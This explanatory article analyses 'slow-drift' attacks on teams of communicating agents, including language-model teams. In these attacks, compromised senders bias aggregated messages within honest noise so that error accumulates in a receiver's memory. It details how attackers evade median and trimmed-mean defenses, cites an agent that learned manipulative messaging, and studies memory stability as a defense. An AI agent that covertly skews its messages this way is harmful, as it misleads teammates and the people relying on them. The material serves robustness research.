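# Slow-drift message attacks: small biases that accumulate in a receiving agent's memory

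## What is a slow-drift message attack, and what do per-step defenses leave open?

In a slow-drift message attack, one member of a team of cooperating agents sends messages that are each slightly wrong in the same direction, and the errors accumulate in a teammate's memory. The agents may be robots, simulated players trained by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), or language models. Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026) named an attack of this kind on language-model teams "Slow Drift" in *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail*, and the idea applies to any agent that combines messages and remembers the result.

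The usual protection against a bad teammate is a robust aggregation rule, which combines messages, for example by taking their median, to limit how much a minority of senders can change the result. This limit holds at each step, but a small error remains every time, and an attacker can choose its sign.

### Agents that see little and remember

The standard model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. The world has a state that no agent sees in full. At each step, every agent gets a local observation and picks an action, then the world changes and produces a reward. An episode is one full run of the task. *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (Xue, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) adds messages to this model by giving each agent two policies, one that chooses actions and one that chooses what to send. Both policies depend on the agent's own history and the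 messages it receives.

Agents often need those messages to do their task, and a receiver that needs them cannot protect itself by ignoring them. In a predator–prey game in *When to Communicate* (Kaman, 2026), five predators that could see only neighbouring cells had 40 steps to find a stationary prey on a 10 × 10 grid. Predators that never communicated succeeded in 0% of episodes, while those that had learned when to communicate succeeded in 88.6%. Predators that communicated constantly succeeded in only 18%, so messages were not enough on their own. *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* (Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar, 2018) introduced the communicating design and also reports a test at a traffic junction, where the cars were given no vision so that they could not solve the task without communicating.

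It also needs a memory, because what it saw or heard ten steps ago may still matter. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason for using a recurrent network, one that carries a vector of numbers from each step to the next. That vector is the hidden state, and it serves as a fixed-size summary of the agent's past. The receiver's update is

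h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t, AGG(m_t))

Here the vector h_t is the receiver's hidden state after step t, and h_{t-1} is the hidden state carried over from the previous step. o_t is the receiver's own observation, and m_t is the set of messages that arrive at step t. The aggregation rule AGG combines those messages into one, and the trained network f merges the result with h_{t-1} and o_t. The receiver then chooses its action from h_t.

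Many designs fit this pattern. In the network of Singh and colleagues, f is an LSTM (long short-term memory, a common recurrent network) and AGG averages the teammates' hidden states, with a switch that lets each sender stay silent. *Learning Multi-Agent Communication Protocol* (2026) gives the scheme in general form, with one function that combines the messages of connected agents and another that updates the hidden state from its previous value. A robust receiver replaces the average with a median or a trimmed mean and keeps the rest of the network unchanged.

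An error in the hidden state is an error in what the agent takes to be true. In Kaman, a small extra layer converts the hidden state into a probability distribution over eight categories, which serves as the agent's belief about the world. Drift here means the accumulated error that false messages leave in the hidden state or in the belief read from it. This error is normally cleared when the episode ends.

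### What the median and the trimmed mean guarantee

A single faulty machine can skew a plain average by any amount, as *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) points out. The paper deals with distributed training, where many machines send proposed corrections to a shared model, but its definitions of the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean apply to messages of any kind. The coordinate-wise median is the middle value of each coordinate across the message vectors. The trimmed mean drops a set fraction of the values at each end of every coordinate's range and averages the rest. Control engineers developed much the same method for networks of machines that must agree on a number. In the algorithms that *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) describes, each node discards up to f of the largest and f of the smallest values from its neighbours at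 every step.

Suppose f of n senders are compromised, f is less than n/2, and the trimmed mean drops the f highest and f lowest values. Every remaining value then lies within the range of the honest messages. If a compromised value survives, at least one of the f values dropped above it must be honest, because only f − 1 other senders are compromised. The same is true of the f values dropped below it. *Resilient Randomized Quantized Consensus* (2017) uses this property in its safety proof. The median also has this property, and it stays closer to the middle of the honest values.

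A different form of the guarantee compares the output with the honest average. *Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2025) studies a server that queries several models and combines their predictions. Under its definition, a rule is robust if the squared distance between its output and the honest average is at most κ times the variance of the honest messages. For the trimmed mean, κ = (6f/(n−2f)) × (1 + f/(n−2f)). With seven senders, one of them compromised, κ is 1.44, so the error is at most 1.2 standard deviations of the honest messages.

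Better design can lower κ, but *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves that κ is at least f/(n−2f) for every aggregation rule. With one compromised sender in seven, this bound is 0.2, so every rule errs by at least about 0.45 standard deviations on some set of messages.

Both guarantees limit the size of the error relative to the honest spread, which is the ordinary variation among messages from uncompromised senders at one step. They don't restrict the error's direction, so an attacker can push the result upwards at steps 1, 2 and 3 and stay within the bound each time.

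Even a single small error can matter if the decision is close. Dhasade and colleagues give an example where the honest average puts probability 1/2 on one class and slightly less on another. Swapping the two probabilities barely changes the vector, but it makes the wrong class the top choice.

### Seven teammates and a moving target

The running example is a receiver tracking a target it cannot see. At each step, seven teammates report how many metres the target has moved since the last step. Honest reports are correct on average, with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1 m. The receiver takes the median of the seven reports and adds it to the target's remembered position.

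If one sender always reports high, its false report falls near the top when the seven reports are sorted, so the middle report is the fourth smallest of the six honest ones. With only honest senders, errors above and below would balance, but the fourth smallest of six is slightly above the centre, with a mean of +0.20 m for normal noise. This is the per-step bias, the average amount by which the attacker shifts the combined message at one step. A trimmed mean that drops one report at each end does a little worse. It discards the false report and the lowest honest one, and the remaining five have a mean of about +0.25 m.

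These figures are upper limits, and detection depends on how large a lie the attacker must tell to get near them. Suppose, for simplicity, that the attacker knows the true movement and overstates it by a fixed amount. The table gives the resulting bias per step.

| Overstatement | Plain average | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | +0.07 m | +0.09 m | +0.13 m |
| 1 m | +0.14 m | +0.17 m | +0.19 m |
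| 2 m | +0.29 m | +0.24 m | +0.20 m |
| 10 m | +1.43 m | +0.25 m | +0.20 m |
| 100 m | +14.29 m | +0.25 m | +0.20 m |

The bottom rows show why people use robust rules. But the top rows show that for lies of 1 m or less, the plain average is the least biased of the three. A lie of 1 m shifts the median almost as far as any lie can, because the median depends on which side of the middle a report falls on and hardly at all on how far out it is.

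A report 1 m too high does not stand out either. An honest sender's report is at least that much too high about one time in six, and in roughly two steps out of three at least one of the six honest teammates reports a higher number than the attacker does. An attacker who could read the other messages first could achieve the full +0.20 m with a less extreme report, by copying the fourth smallest honest one. Yin and colleagues noted the same difficulty in distributed training, where false messages of moderate size are hard to detect and can still reduce performance considerably.

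The receiver cannot detect the bias from a single step of its own output either, because the median of seven honest reports is typically off by about 0.46 m, more than twice the attacker's contribution. Honest errors change sign from step to step, but the attacker's contribution has the same sign on average and is added to the remembered position at every step. How far the accumulated bias grows depends on how much of the past the memory keeps.

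A larger team helps only if the share of compromised senders falls, since a hundred among seven hundred do as much harm per step as one among seven. In *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, de Juan and Mazuelas (2025) split the error of such estimates into a part that shrinks as samples are added and an asymptotic bias that does not. For normal data, the smallest achievable asymptotic bias is proportional to the corrupted fraction. The median achieves this proportionality and the trimmed mean does slightly worse, which agrees with the 0.20 and 0.25 above. *Robust Pareto Set Identification with Contaminated Bandit Feedback* (2022), which is about choosing among options with noisy payoffs, gives a formula for the median's unavoidable bias in very large samples. With one report in seven corrupted, this bias is about 0.21 standard deviations.

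A better rule for combining the reports from one step would not remove the bias. Adrover and Ruiz (2025), in *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings*, cite Peter Huber's 1964 result that the median has the smallest worst-case bias among all estimates of a centre that shift along with the data.

Such rules are memoryless, meaning they use only the current step's messages. *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (2026) makes this point about ensembles of prediction models, where the median and the trimmed mean suppress outliers on the current request but keep no record of which models have been reliable. In its experiment with ten models, some always reported a low probability. Under the median, the share of positive cases missed rose from 12.4% with no such model to 15.2% with one and 27.6% with three. Each request was independent, so these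 figures measure the harm within single steps, without any accumulation.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

The attacker controls the same minority of senders for the whole episode, and the receiver does not know which ones they are. In *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022) likewise assume that fewer than half of the incoming messages are false, reasoning that an attacker could hardly take over a majority unnoticed. If the attacker could instead look at all seven reports before choosing which one to replace, it would swap the lowest for a high one, and the bias of the median would rise from 0.20 m to about 0.35 m.

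An attacker may know the receiver's network (white-box) or not (black-box). Sun and colleagues want a defense that holds against both kinds of attacker. Xue and colleagues consider only black-box attackers because they think assuming full knowledge is too idealistic. The distinction hardly matters in the running example, where an attacker needs to know only which direction is up and roughly how noisy the honest reports are.

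Xue and colleagues also describe how a compromised sender might stay hidden by adding a perturbation to its normal message and otherwise behaving as before. Their attacker learns its perturbations by trying to lower the team's total reward over the episode, with a penalty for straying far from the normal message. This objective allows a steady push in one direction but doesn't require it.

The sender need not intend harm. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a cooperative team, froze its behaviour, and replaced one member with an agent rewarded only for its own results. That agent learned to send manipulative messages although nobody had asked it to harm the others. In the running example, the bias could also come from a badly calibrated sensor that always reads a metre high.

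The attacker cannot change the receiver's own observations (o_t in the update). This limits the attack, because a receiver that observes the target directly may be able to correct its memory. The receiver in the running example has no direct observations of the target, so in this respect the example is a hard case for the defender.

Robust rules handle a single large false message well. A report of 100 m, sent once, moves the plain average by about 14 m but the median by an average of 0.20 m. A slow-drift attacker moves the median by the same 0.20 m with a much smaller false report, and does so repeatedly.

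A slow-drift attack also differs from poisoning, in which the attacker changes the network by corrupting its training. Here the network was trained in a clean environment, and the attacker corrupts only the hidden state, leaving the functions f and AGG as designed. The mathematics is partly the same, since in the training scheme of Yin and colleagues a central machine adds a median of the workers' messages to the model's parameters each round, much as the receiver adds a median to its remembered position. But a receiver can remove the error by clearing its hidden state between episodes, while a poisoned model has to be retrained.

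## When does a small bias add up in memory, and when does it fade?

Two properties of the receiver's memory decide how far a steady bias accumulates: the share of an old error that survives each step, which is the retention factor a, and the weight g that the memory gives to new input. With a per-step bias of b, the average drift e_t after step t is

e_t = a·e_{t-1} + g·b

The first step leaves an error of g·b. At the second step a share a of that error survives and another g·b arrives on top of it. After T steps the drift is

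e_T = g·b·(1 + a + a² + … + a^(T−1)) = g·b·(1 − a^T)/(1 − a)

When a is below 1, a^T shrinks towards zero and the drift levels off at g·b/(1−a). When a is 1, every term in the sum is 1, so the drift grows linearly, as g·b·T. When a is above 1, the drift grows exponentially. *Stable Recurrent Models* (Miller and Hardt, 2019) uses the same sum to show that training a recurrent network can fail to converge when a exceeds 1.

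In the running example, the receiver adds each median in full and nothing removes an old error, so a = 1 and g = 1. A bias of 0.20 m per step then becomes 20 m after 100 steps. If the receiver can see the target dimly and moves its remembered position 10% of the way towards what it sees before adding each report, then a = 0.9 and the drift levels off at 2 m. With a correction of only 1% per step, a = 0.99 and the drift reaches 12.7 m after 100 steps. The last column of the table gives the typical random error with seven honest senders, counting only the noise in their reports.

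| Retention factor a | Drift after 10 steps | Drift after 100 steps | Limit | Random error after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.3 m | 2.0 m | 2.0 m | 1.1 m |
| 0.99 | 1.9 m | 12.7 m | 20 m | 3.0 m |
| 1 | 2.0 m | 20.0 m | none | 4.6 m |
| 1.01 | 2.1 m | 34.1 m | none | 8.1 m |

Over 10 steps the bottom three rows hardly differ. A memory with a = 0.99 takes about 100 steps to lose most of an error, so in a short episode it behaves almost like one that loses nothing.

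### Bias grows with time, noise with its square root

Honest errors also add up, but they partly cancel. If the errors are independent, their variances add, so the standard deviation of the total grows with the square root of the number of steps. The median's typical error of 0.46 m at one step grows to about 4.6 m (0.46 × √100) after 100 steps.

The accumulated bias exceeds the accumulated noise from about the sixth step. After 100 steps it is more than four times as large, and the average attacked run ends 20 m from the target's true position. Without an attack, 19 runs in 20 would end within about 9 m of that position.

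### Memories that average do not accumulate

Many memories don't add their inputs. Suppose the seven teammates report the distance to a fixed charging point, and the receiver keeps a running estimate by mixing 99% of the old value with 1% of the new median. Here a = 0.99 and g = 0.01. Any memory of this kind has g = 1 − a, so the limit g·b/(1−a) equals b. The error rises toward 0.20 m but never exceeds it, however long the attack lasts. With a longer memory, the error approaches the limit more slowly.

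A plain average of 100 medians has a bias of 0.20 m and a random error of about 0.05 m, each a hundredth of the figure for the adding memory. The bias is just as large relative to the random error as in the adding memory, but it stays the same size as at a single step, so a receiver that can tolerate it at one step can tolerate it after 100.

The content of the messages therefore matters as much as the network that receives them. If the teammates in the running example reported where the target is instead of how far it has moved, the receiver could overwrite its memory at every step, and its average error would never exceed 0.20 m. The messages vulnerable to slow drift are those that a receiver has to add up, such as movements, counts, or pieces of evidence.

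Evidence adds up on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two hypotheses. Suppose a receiver starts at 50% and the honest messages favour neither side. An attacker who shifts the log-odds by 0.05 per step raises them to 5 after 100 steps, a probability of 99.3%. If honest messages instead moved the log-odds by 0.1 per step towards the truth, the same attack in the opposite direction would only halve the speed at which the receiver reached the right answer. The attacker can reverse the belief only if the bias per step is larger than the average honest evidence, so the receiver is more vulnerable on hard questions, where honest evidence is weak.

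Belief errors also fade when the world keeps changing. Boyen and Koller (2013), in *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, studied a program that tracks a changing system with a simplified probability distribution, which adds a small error at every step. They proved that random changes in the system shrink the gap between the true and simplified distributions, measured by relative entropy, to at most 1 − γ times its previous size at each step. Here γ is the smallest overlap, in total probability, between the next-step distributions of any two current states. By the same sum as before, if each step adds an error of ε, the total stays below ε/γ.

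If the two hypotheses are two rooms, and the target switches rooms with probability 10% at each step, γ is 0.2. The attacker's bias of 0.05 per step then accumulates only until the log-odds level off at about 0.25, a probability of 56%, compared with 99.3% for a target that never moves. For the unmoving target, γ is zero and the theorem gives no protection. The guarantee also averages over observations that the true system generates, and an attacker's messages need not resemble those observations. The theorem therefore shows why belief errors can fade, but doesn't guarantee that they will fade under attack.

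### What trained networks do

The two most common recurrent networks differ in whether they can add. An LSTM stores its long-term memory in a vector called the cell, with the update

c_t = f_t ∘ c_{t-1} + i_t ∘ c̃_t

Here c̃_t is the candidate, the proposed new content computed from the input and the previous hidden state, and ∘ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The forget gate f_t and the input gate i_t correspond to a and g. They are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at each step. Neither value constrains the other, so both can be close to 1, and the cell then adds up its inputs.

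A gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is a simpler network with the update

h_t = z_t ∘ h_{t-1} + (1 − z_t) ∘ h̃_t

The two weights sum to 1, as in an averaging memory, and the candidate h̃_t lies between −1 and 1, so the state also stays in that range.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, trained small LSTMs and GRUs to recognise strings of a's followed by equally many b's, with up to 100 of each letter. One coordinate of the LSTM's cell learned to count up for each a and down for each b, and the network worked for up to 256 of each. Beyond that it failed because its steps up and down did not quite match; Weiss and colleagues give the example of adding 0.99 and subtracting only 0.98. This is drift at a = 1 with no attacker, since the network's own imprecision supplies the bias. The ability to add that lets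 the LSTM count also exposes it to steady bias. The GRU had no clear counter and did worse, even on lengths it had seen in training. On 1,000 test strings, the LSTM was right every time and the GRU 87% of the time.

A GRU can accumulate a small bias even though its update looks like an average. Its candidate also depends on the previous state, and if the candidate reproduces the old value with the new input added, the GRU keeps a running sum until it reaches the edge of its range. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) found such behaviour in LSTMs, GRUs and two simpler designs trained to judge whether reviews were positive or negative. The hidden state moved along a line attractor, a nearly one-dimensional track on which it can rest at any point. It moved one way for words like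 "amazing", the other way for words like "horrible", and hardly at all for neutral words.

These networks mostly add up their inputs. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020), a follow-up, also describes a line attractor in a GRU trained on Yelp reviews. Shuffling the words of each review lowered that network's accuracy by only about 4%.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues also measured how long the memory lasts. Near a resting point the network's update is approximately

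Δh_t = J_rec·Δh_{t-1} + J_inp·x_t

where Δh is the distance from the resting point, x_t is the input, and the matrices J_rec and J_inp measure how strongly the new state responds to the old state and to the input. This is the drift equation with matrices in place of a and g. The hidden state has many directions, and each has its own retention factor, given by an eigenvalue of J_rec. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest direction had a time constant of roughly 1,000 words and the next two of roughly 100, which correspond to a ≈ 0.999 and a ≈ 0.99. The others faded faster. The average review had about 175 words, so at the end the slowest direction still held about 84% of the first word's effect.

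With a = 0.999, the drift in the running example would be 19 m after 100 steps, almost the same as with perfect retention. But a bias reaches that level only if it points along the slow direction, because a push in most other directions disappears quickly. This gives a receiver little protection, since the network's verdict also depended on the slow direction. These networks processed text and had no teammates. Whether a communicating agent has an equally slow direction depends on whether its task rewards accumulating information over a whole episode.

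### Tipping from one stable pattern to another

In a nonlinear network the retention factor can change with the state. Take a network with a single number as its memory:

h_t = tanh(1.5·h_{t-1} + u_t)

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and u_t is the input. Without input, the memory has two stable values, −0.86 and +0.86, which might stand for "the target went left" and "the target went right". Near either value, a is about 0.39, so a small error fades within a few steps. Halfway between them, a is 1.5, so errors grow.

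Suppose the memory state is at −0.86 and an attacker adds a constant 0.20 to the input. The state rises to about −0.65 and stays there until the attack ends, then returns to −0.86. If the attacker adds 0.25 instead, the state rises slowly, crosses zero at the 16th step, and settles at a positive value, which represents the opposite belief. The receiver keeps this belief after the attack ends, with the state at +0.86. The threshold between these outcomes is about 0.21, so a test that measured drift only under weaker attacks would miss the lasting change in belief.

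### Input-to-state stability

Control engineers have a precise condition that rules out both unlimited accumulation and tipping. A network is incrementally input-to-state stable if any two runs of it satisfy

‖x_k − x'_k‖ ≤ β(‖x_0 − x'_0‖, k) + γ(max_j ‖u_j − u'_j‖)

The left side is the distance between the two hidden states after k steps. The function β accounts for the difference between the starting states and shrinks to zero as k grows. The function γ, unrelated to the overlap above, depends only on the largest difference between the two input sequences at any step and is zero when the sequences are identical.

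If one run is clean and the other is attacked, both start from the same state, so the drift can never exceed γ of the largest change the attacker makes to the combined message. Bonassi, Farina and colleagues (2021), in *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control*, draw this conclusion for adversarial inputs in general. They also note that an incrementally stable network has only one resting state for each constant input, so the two-valued memory above does not qualify. The bound can still allow a large drift. The drift equation meets the condition whenever 0 ≤ a < 1, with γ equal to the change times g/(1−a). At a = 0.99 and g = 1, γ is 100 times the change.

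Plain input-to-state stability is weaker because it limits the size of the state for inputs of a given size, but does not directly limit the distance between a clean run and an attacked one. Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini (2020) prove in *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks* that a GRU state starting between −1 and 1 stays in that range whatever the inputs. The state can still be wrong within that range.

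Engineers can check stability from a network's weights. For the simplest recurrent network, h_t = tanh(W·h_{t-1} + U·x_t), Miller and Hardt use the condition ‖W‖ < 1, meaning that the matrix W shrinks every vector. Any difference between two states then shrinks at each step, which gives the incremental form. For one layer of an LSTM, De Carli, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2025), in *Infinity-Norm-Based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, prove plain input-to-state stability when

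σ_f + σ_i·‖R‖ < 1

The term σ_f is an upper limit on the forget gate over all permitted inputs, and σ_i is the same for the input gate. R holds the weights through which the previous hidden state enters the candidate, and ‖R‖ is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. σ_f limits how much of the old cell survives directly, and σ_i‖R‖ limits how much returns through the candidate. Their sum is a worst-case retention factor, which must be below 1. If the forget gate can reach 0.9 and the input gate 0.5, ‖R‖ has to be below 0.2. Incremental conditions for gated networks need further terms, because a changed message also changes the gates.

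These tests are sufficient but not necessary for bounded drift, and they are often far too strict. Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini trained a GRU to predict the water levels in a simulated system of four tanks. Their incremental condition requires a certain number to be negative, and after ordinary training that number was above 3,000. The network still predicted about as well as one trained to meet the condition, scoring 97.21% against 97.05% on their measure of fit. *Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems* (2025) argues that the GRU conditions are strict because they use worst-case bounds. Such a bound combines the largest possible gate values with the largest possible weights, even if no input produces them together. A network's failure to pass the test is therefore only weak evidence that its drift is unbounded.

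To narrow the gap, Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI System Resiliency*, use a limit on the LSTM's state to tighten the limits on its gates, then use those to tighten the limit on the state. Repeating this on 20 LSTMs with random weights lowered the critical number by 32% on average and brought all 20 within the guarantee. The method helped much less with a network trained to predict the levels in two water tanks.

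Sampling is another way to estimate a bound. In *LSTM Neural Networks*, Bonassi, Terzi and colleagues (2019) warned that the bound from their stability condition might be too conservative, and estimated the range of outputs from 2,964 randomly drawn runs instead. Sampling suits a factory with ordinary disturbances, but an attacker doesn't choose messages at random, so a limit that holds for 99% of random runs may fail against deliberately chosen messages.

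### What stability costs

Designers could require stability if doing so didn't hurt a network's performance. Miller and Hardt tested whether it does by training ordinary networks on four tasks and then retraining them with the stability conditions enforced.

| Task and measure | Simple network, ordinary | Simple network, stable | LSTM, ordinary | LSTM, stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting music (error, lower is better) | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
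| Labelling words in travel queries (F1 score, higher is better) | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Predicting the next word (perplexity, lower is better) | 146.7 | 143.5 | 95.7 | 113.2 |
| Predicting the next character (bits per character, lower is better) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

Enforcing stability had almost no effect on the simple network's performance. It made the LSTM considerably worse on both language tasks, and on next-character prediction it eliminated the LSTM's advantage. The comparison may overstate the loss, because Miller and Hardt did not retune the training settings for the stable versions and describe their stability condition for the LSTM as fairly restrictive.

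Miller and Hardt then tested the ordinary LSTMs on real text. They searched for pairs of hidden states that the network would drive apart, but even the worst pairs they found moved closer together over about 80 steps for the character model and about 100 for the word model. They conclude that these nominally unstable networks operate in the stable regime on the data they process, and that requiring stability reduces performance much less than the table suggests.

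This result is only partly reassuring for a receiver under attack. Kaman's predators had 40 steps to find their prey, so a memory that needs 80 steps to shed an error could accumulate bias throughout an episode of that length. The measurement also used inputs from real text, and an attacker may find other inputs whose errors fade more slowly. The result is consistent with the time constant of 1,000 words in the review classifiers, because predicting the next character depends mainly on recent text, whereas judging a review means adding up evidence from beginning to end.

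Later work in control engineering found that enforcing stability had little or no downside when the system being modelled is itself stable. In the four-tank study, the stable GRU lost 0.16 percentage points of fit and needed 640 passes through the training data instead of 383. De Carli and colleagues modelled an industrial oven that shrinks plastic film around packs of bottles. Their stability-trained LSTM and GRU predicted its temperatures better than ordinary versions did, though on a single test run. Yoshihara and colleagues, however, found that tightening the constraint in their two-tank system made the network recover faster from a disturbance but predict less accurately. They expect the loss of accuracy to become a serious problem for tasks that depend on long-term memory. Bonassi, Farina and colleagues advise enforcing stability only where the real system has a similar property, since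 doing so elsewhere may produce a poor model.

Unlike an oven's temperature, a moving target's position does not return to its old value after a disturbance. If two targets start 10 m apart and make the same movements, they stay 10 m apart, and a correct memory has to preserve that difference. An incrementally stable memory would gradually erase it, because such a memory makes any two runs converge once their inputs agree. The receiver in the running example therefore cannot be both incrementally stable and accurate while it relies on reports of movement alone. Defenses that make the memory leak or reset it deliberately give up some of this accuracy.

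## Can any rule that looks only at the current round stop a patient attacker?

In distributed training, no such rule can guarantee it. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that every rule of this kind has training problems on which an error remains however long the training runs. ("Byzantine" is the field's word for participants that may send anything at all.)

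In their setting, a server holds the model's parameters, x, and sends them to n workers. Each worker uses a small random sample of data to compute a gradient, the direction in which the model's loss rises fastest. The server combines the gradients and moves the parameters a small step the opposite way. Because the samples are random, honest gradients scatter around the true one, with variance at most σ². The same workers, a share δ of the total, are compromised throughout, and they can see the honest gradients before sending their own. The gradients correspond to the messages in a team of agents, and the parameters to the receiver's memory.

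### Rules that ignore who sent what

Karimireddy and colleagues call an algorithm permutation-invariant if shuffling the senders' names never changes its output, even with a different shuffle in each round. The median and the trimmed mean are permutation-invariant because they sort the values without using the names.

Karimireddy and colleagues argue that no memoryless rule depends on which worker sent which message. A worker's name is informative only if the server can connect the current message with earlier ones from the same worker, which a memoryless rule doesn't keep. This assumes that the server has no prior reason to trust one worker more than another. A rule that always gave extra weight to a known safe machine would use only the current round but still depend on names.

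The definition also covers many rules that have a memory. A server could store every gradient it ever received, or average its last 100 medians, and its rule would still be permutation-invariant as long as it ignored who sent what.

The theorem says that for any permutation-invariant algorithm there is a problem on which the expected loss after t rounds exceeds the minimum by at least the order of

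δσ²/μ

Here μ is the curvature of the loss, or how steeply it rises away from its minimum. The loss is a smooth bowl with a single lowest point, which makes the problem easy by the standards of the field. Karimireddy and colleagues describe the result as divergence, but for any fixed μ above zero, the theorem shows only that the error never falls below a fixed positive level. That level grows without limit only as μ approaches zero and the bowl becomes flat.

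Later work treats the result as settled. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) says that robust rules alone are vulnerable to small, indistinguishable biases that accumulate. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) repeats that methods which ignore the order of the gradients within each round cannot provably reach any chosen accuracy under attack.

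### Two problems that produce the same messages

The proof constructs two training problems that have different answers, but in which the workers send the server the same collections of numbers. Suppose there are 100 workers, up to 24 of which may be compromised, with σ = 1 and μ = 0.1.

In the first problem, every worker is honest. Each one usually sends 0.1x, but with probability 4% it draws an unusual sample and sends 0.1x − 5. The average gradient is therefore 0.1x − 0.2, so the correct answer is x = 2, where the average is zero. In a typical round, about four workers send the unusual value.

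In the second problem, every honest worker always sends 0.1x, and the correct answer is 0. The 24 compromised workers imitate the first problem. In each round they draw a random count from the same distribution as the number of unusual gradients in the first problem, and that many of them send 0.1x − 5. The count averages four and almost never exceeds 24, so 24 workers are enough.

A server that ignores names receives the same mixture of values in both problems, so it must treat them alike. Settling at 0 is wrong in the first problem, settling at 2 is wrong in the second, and settling at 1 is wrong in both. In the general proof, the unusual gradients have probability δ/6, and the two answers are far enough apart to give a loss of order δσ²/μ.

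A server that recorded which worker sent each gradient could tell the two problems apart. After 100 rounds, it would have received about 400 unusual gradients. In the first problem, these would be spread over all the workers, about four each, while in the second, 76 workers would never have sent one.

The median fails in the first problem, where nobody attacks, because it discards the rare gradients that carry the entire correction and so settles at 0. The plain average solves the first problem but fails in the second. The theorem therefore shows that a rule that ignores who sent each message cannot be both safe against disguised attackers and correct when rare honest messages matter. It does not show that every robust rule loses to an attacker on every task.

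### The same result from a steady push

The drift equation gives the size of the error more directly. Take a loss of (μ/2)·x², whose minimum is at 0, and suppose the attacker shifts the combined gradient by b in every round. With a step size of η, the parameter follows

x_t = x_{t-1} − η(μ·x_{t-1} − b) = (1 − ημ)·x_{t-1} + η·b

The retention factor is a = 1 − ημ and the weight on new input is g = η, so the error levels off at g·b/(1−a) = b/μ. A smaller step size η slows the drift but doesn't change its limit, because it reduces the attacker's push and the honest workers' correction in the same proportion. With η = 0.1, μ = 0.1 and b = 0.2, a is 0.99 and the error approaches 2, which is also the distance between the two answers in the proof.

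An error of b/μ raises the loss by b²/(2μ). According to *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (Dorfman, Yehya and Levy, 2024), attackers who stay within the range of the honest noise can introduce a bias of order √δ·σ in each round. Substituting this for b gives an increase on the scale of δσ²/(2μ), as in the theorem.

The factor √δ comes from the noise in the proof, where rare gradients lie very far from the rest. With normal noise the attacker can cause less bias, since the smallest achievable bias is proportional to δ. If one sender in seven is compromised, the difference is modest, with a bias of 0.38 standard deviations under the proof's noise and 0.20 for the median under normal noise. If 1% of a very large team is compromised, the figures are 0.10 and about 0.013. Karimireddy and colleagues expect nearly normal noise in standard image recognition with large samples, and a heavier tail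 in language tasks or on unbalanced data.

Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, used this kind of steady push in a second proof. They constructed an aggregation rule that meets the robustness definition with constant κ but errs in a chosen direction by as much as κ allows. The errors accumulate until training in effect minimises a skewed loss, leaving an error of order κσ²/μ when the workers' data are alike. This result concerns the worst rule with a given κ, so a particular rule may do better. The theorem of Karimireddy and colleagues, by contrast, covers every permutation-invariant algorithm.

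### The attack that prompted the theorem

The theorem explained an attack that researchers already knew from experiments. In *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019), the compromised workers all sent the same vector, shifted from the honest average by a fixed number of standard deviations in every coordinate. The shift was small enough that some honest workers' vectors were further from the average. The attackers could estimate the average and the spread from their own data, so they did not need to see the honest messages.

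One test used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. Without an attack, the network classified 59.6% of test images correctly. The table shows how accuracy changed when 20% of the workers shifted their messages by one standard deviation. Krum is a rule that adopts the single message closest to its neighbours, and Bulyan combines Krum with a trimmed mean. The reported falls in accuracy must be relative, since a fall of 66 percentage points would exceed the original accuracy.

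| Rule | Reported fall in accuracy | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | about 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | about 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | about 29% |
| Krum | 66% | about 20% |

The plain average did best, as it does in the running example for lies of 1 m or less. *A Little Is Enough* explains in its published abstract that the defenses consistently selected the compromised workers and discarded legitimate ones.

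In a separate test, Baruch and colleagues shifted the parameters of every worker and used no defense, which isolates the effect of the bias. A shift of half a standard deviation cut accuracy from 59.6% to 28.4% on CIFAR-10, but only from 96.1% to 89.0% on MNIST, a simpler set of handwritten digits. They suggest that workers disagree more on the harder task, which leaves room for a larger bias.

Karimireddy and colleagues repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers and a deeper network. Accuracy fell significantly under every robust rule they tried, compared with plain averaging without an attack. They list five attackers for this kind of attack in the main text but 11 in the appendix. In the appendix they also report a shift of about 1.06 standard deviations, which is what the method of Baruch and colleagues gives for 11 attackers; for five, it would give about 0.25. The drop may therefore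 reflect an attack by 44% of the workers rather than 20%.

Neither experiment compared the steady shift with one of the same size whose direction changed from round to round. Both measured only the total harm from a small repeated lie, so the reason to attribute much of that harm to accumulation comes from the theory.

### A team reward higher than any honest agent received

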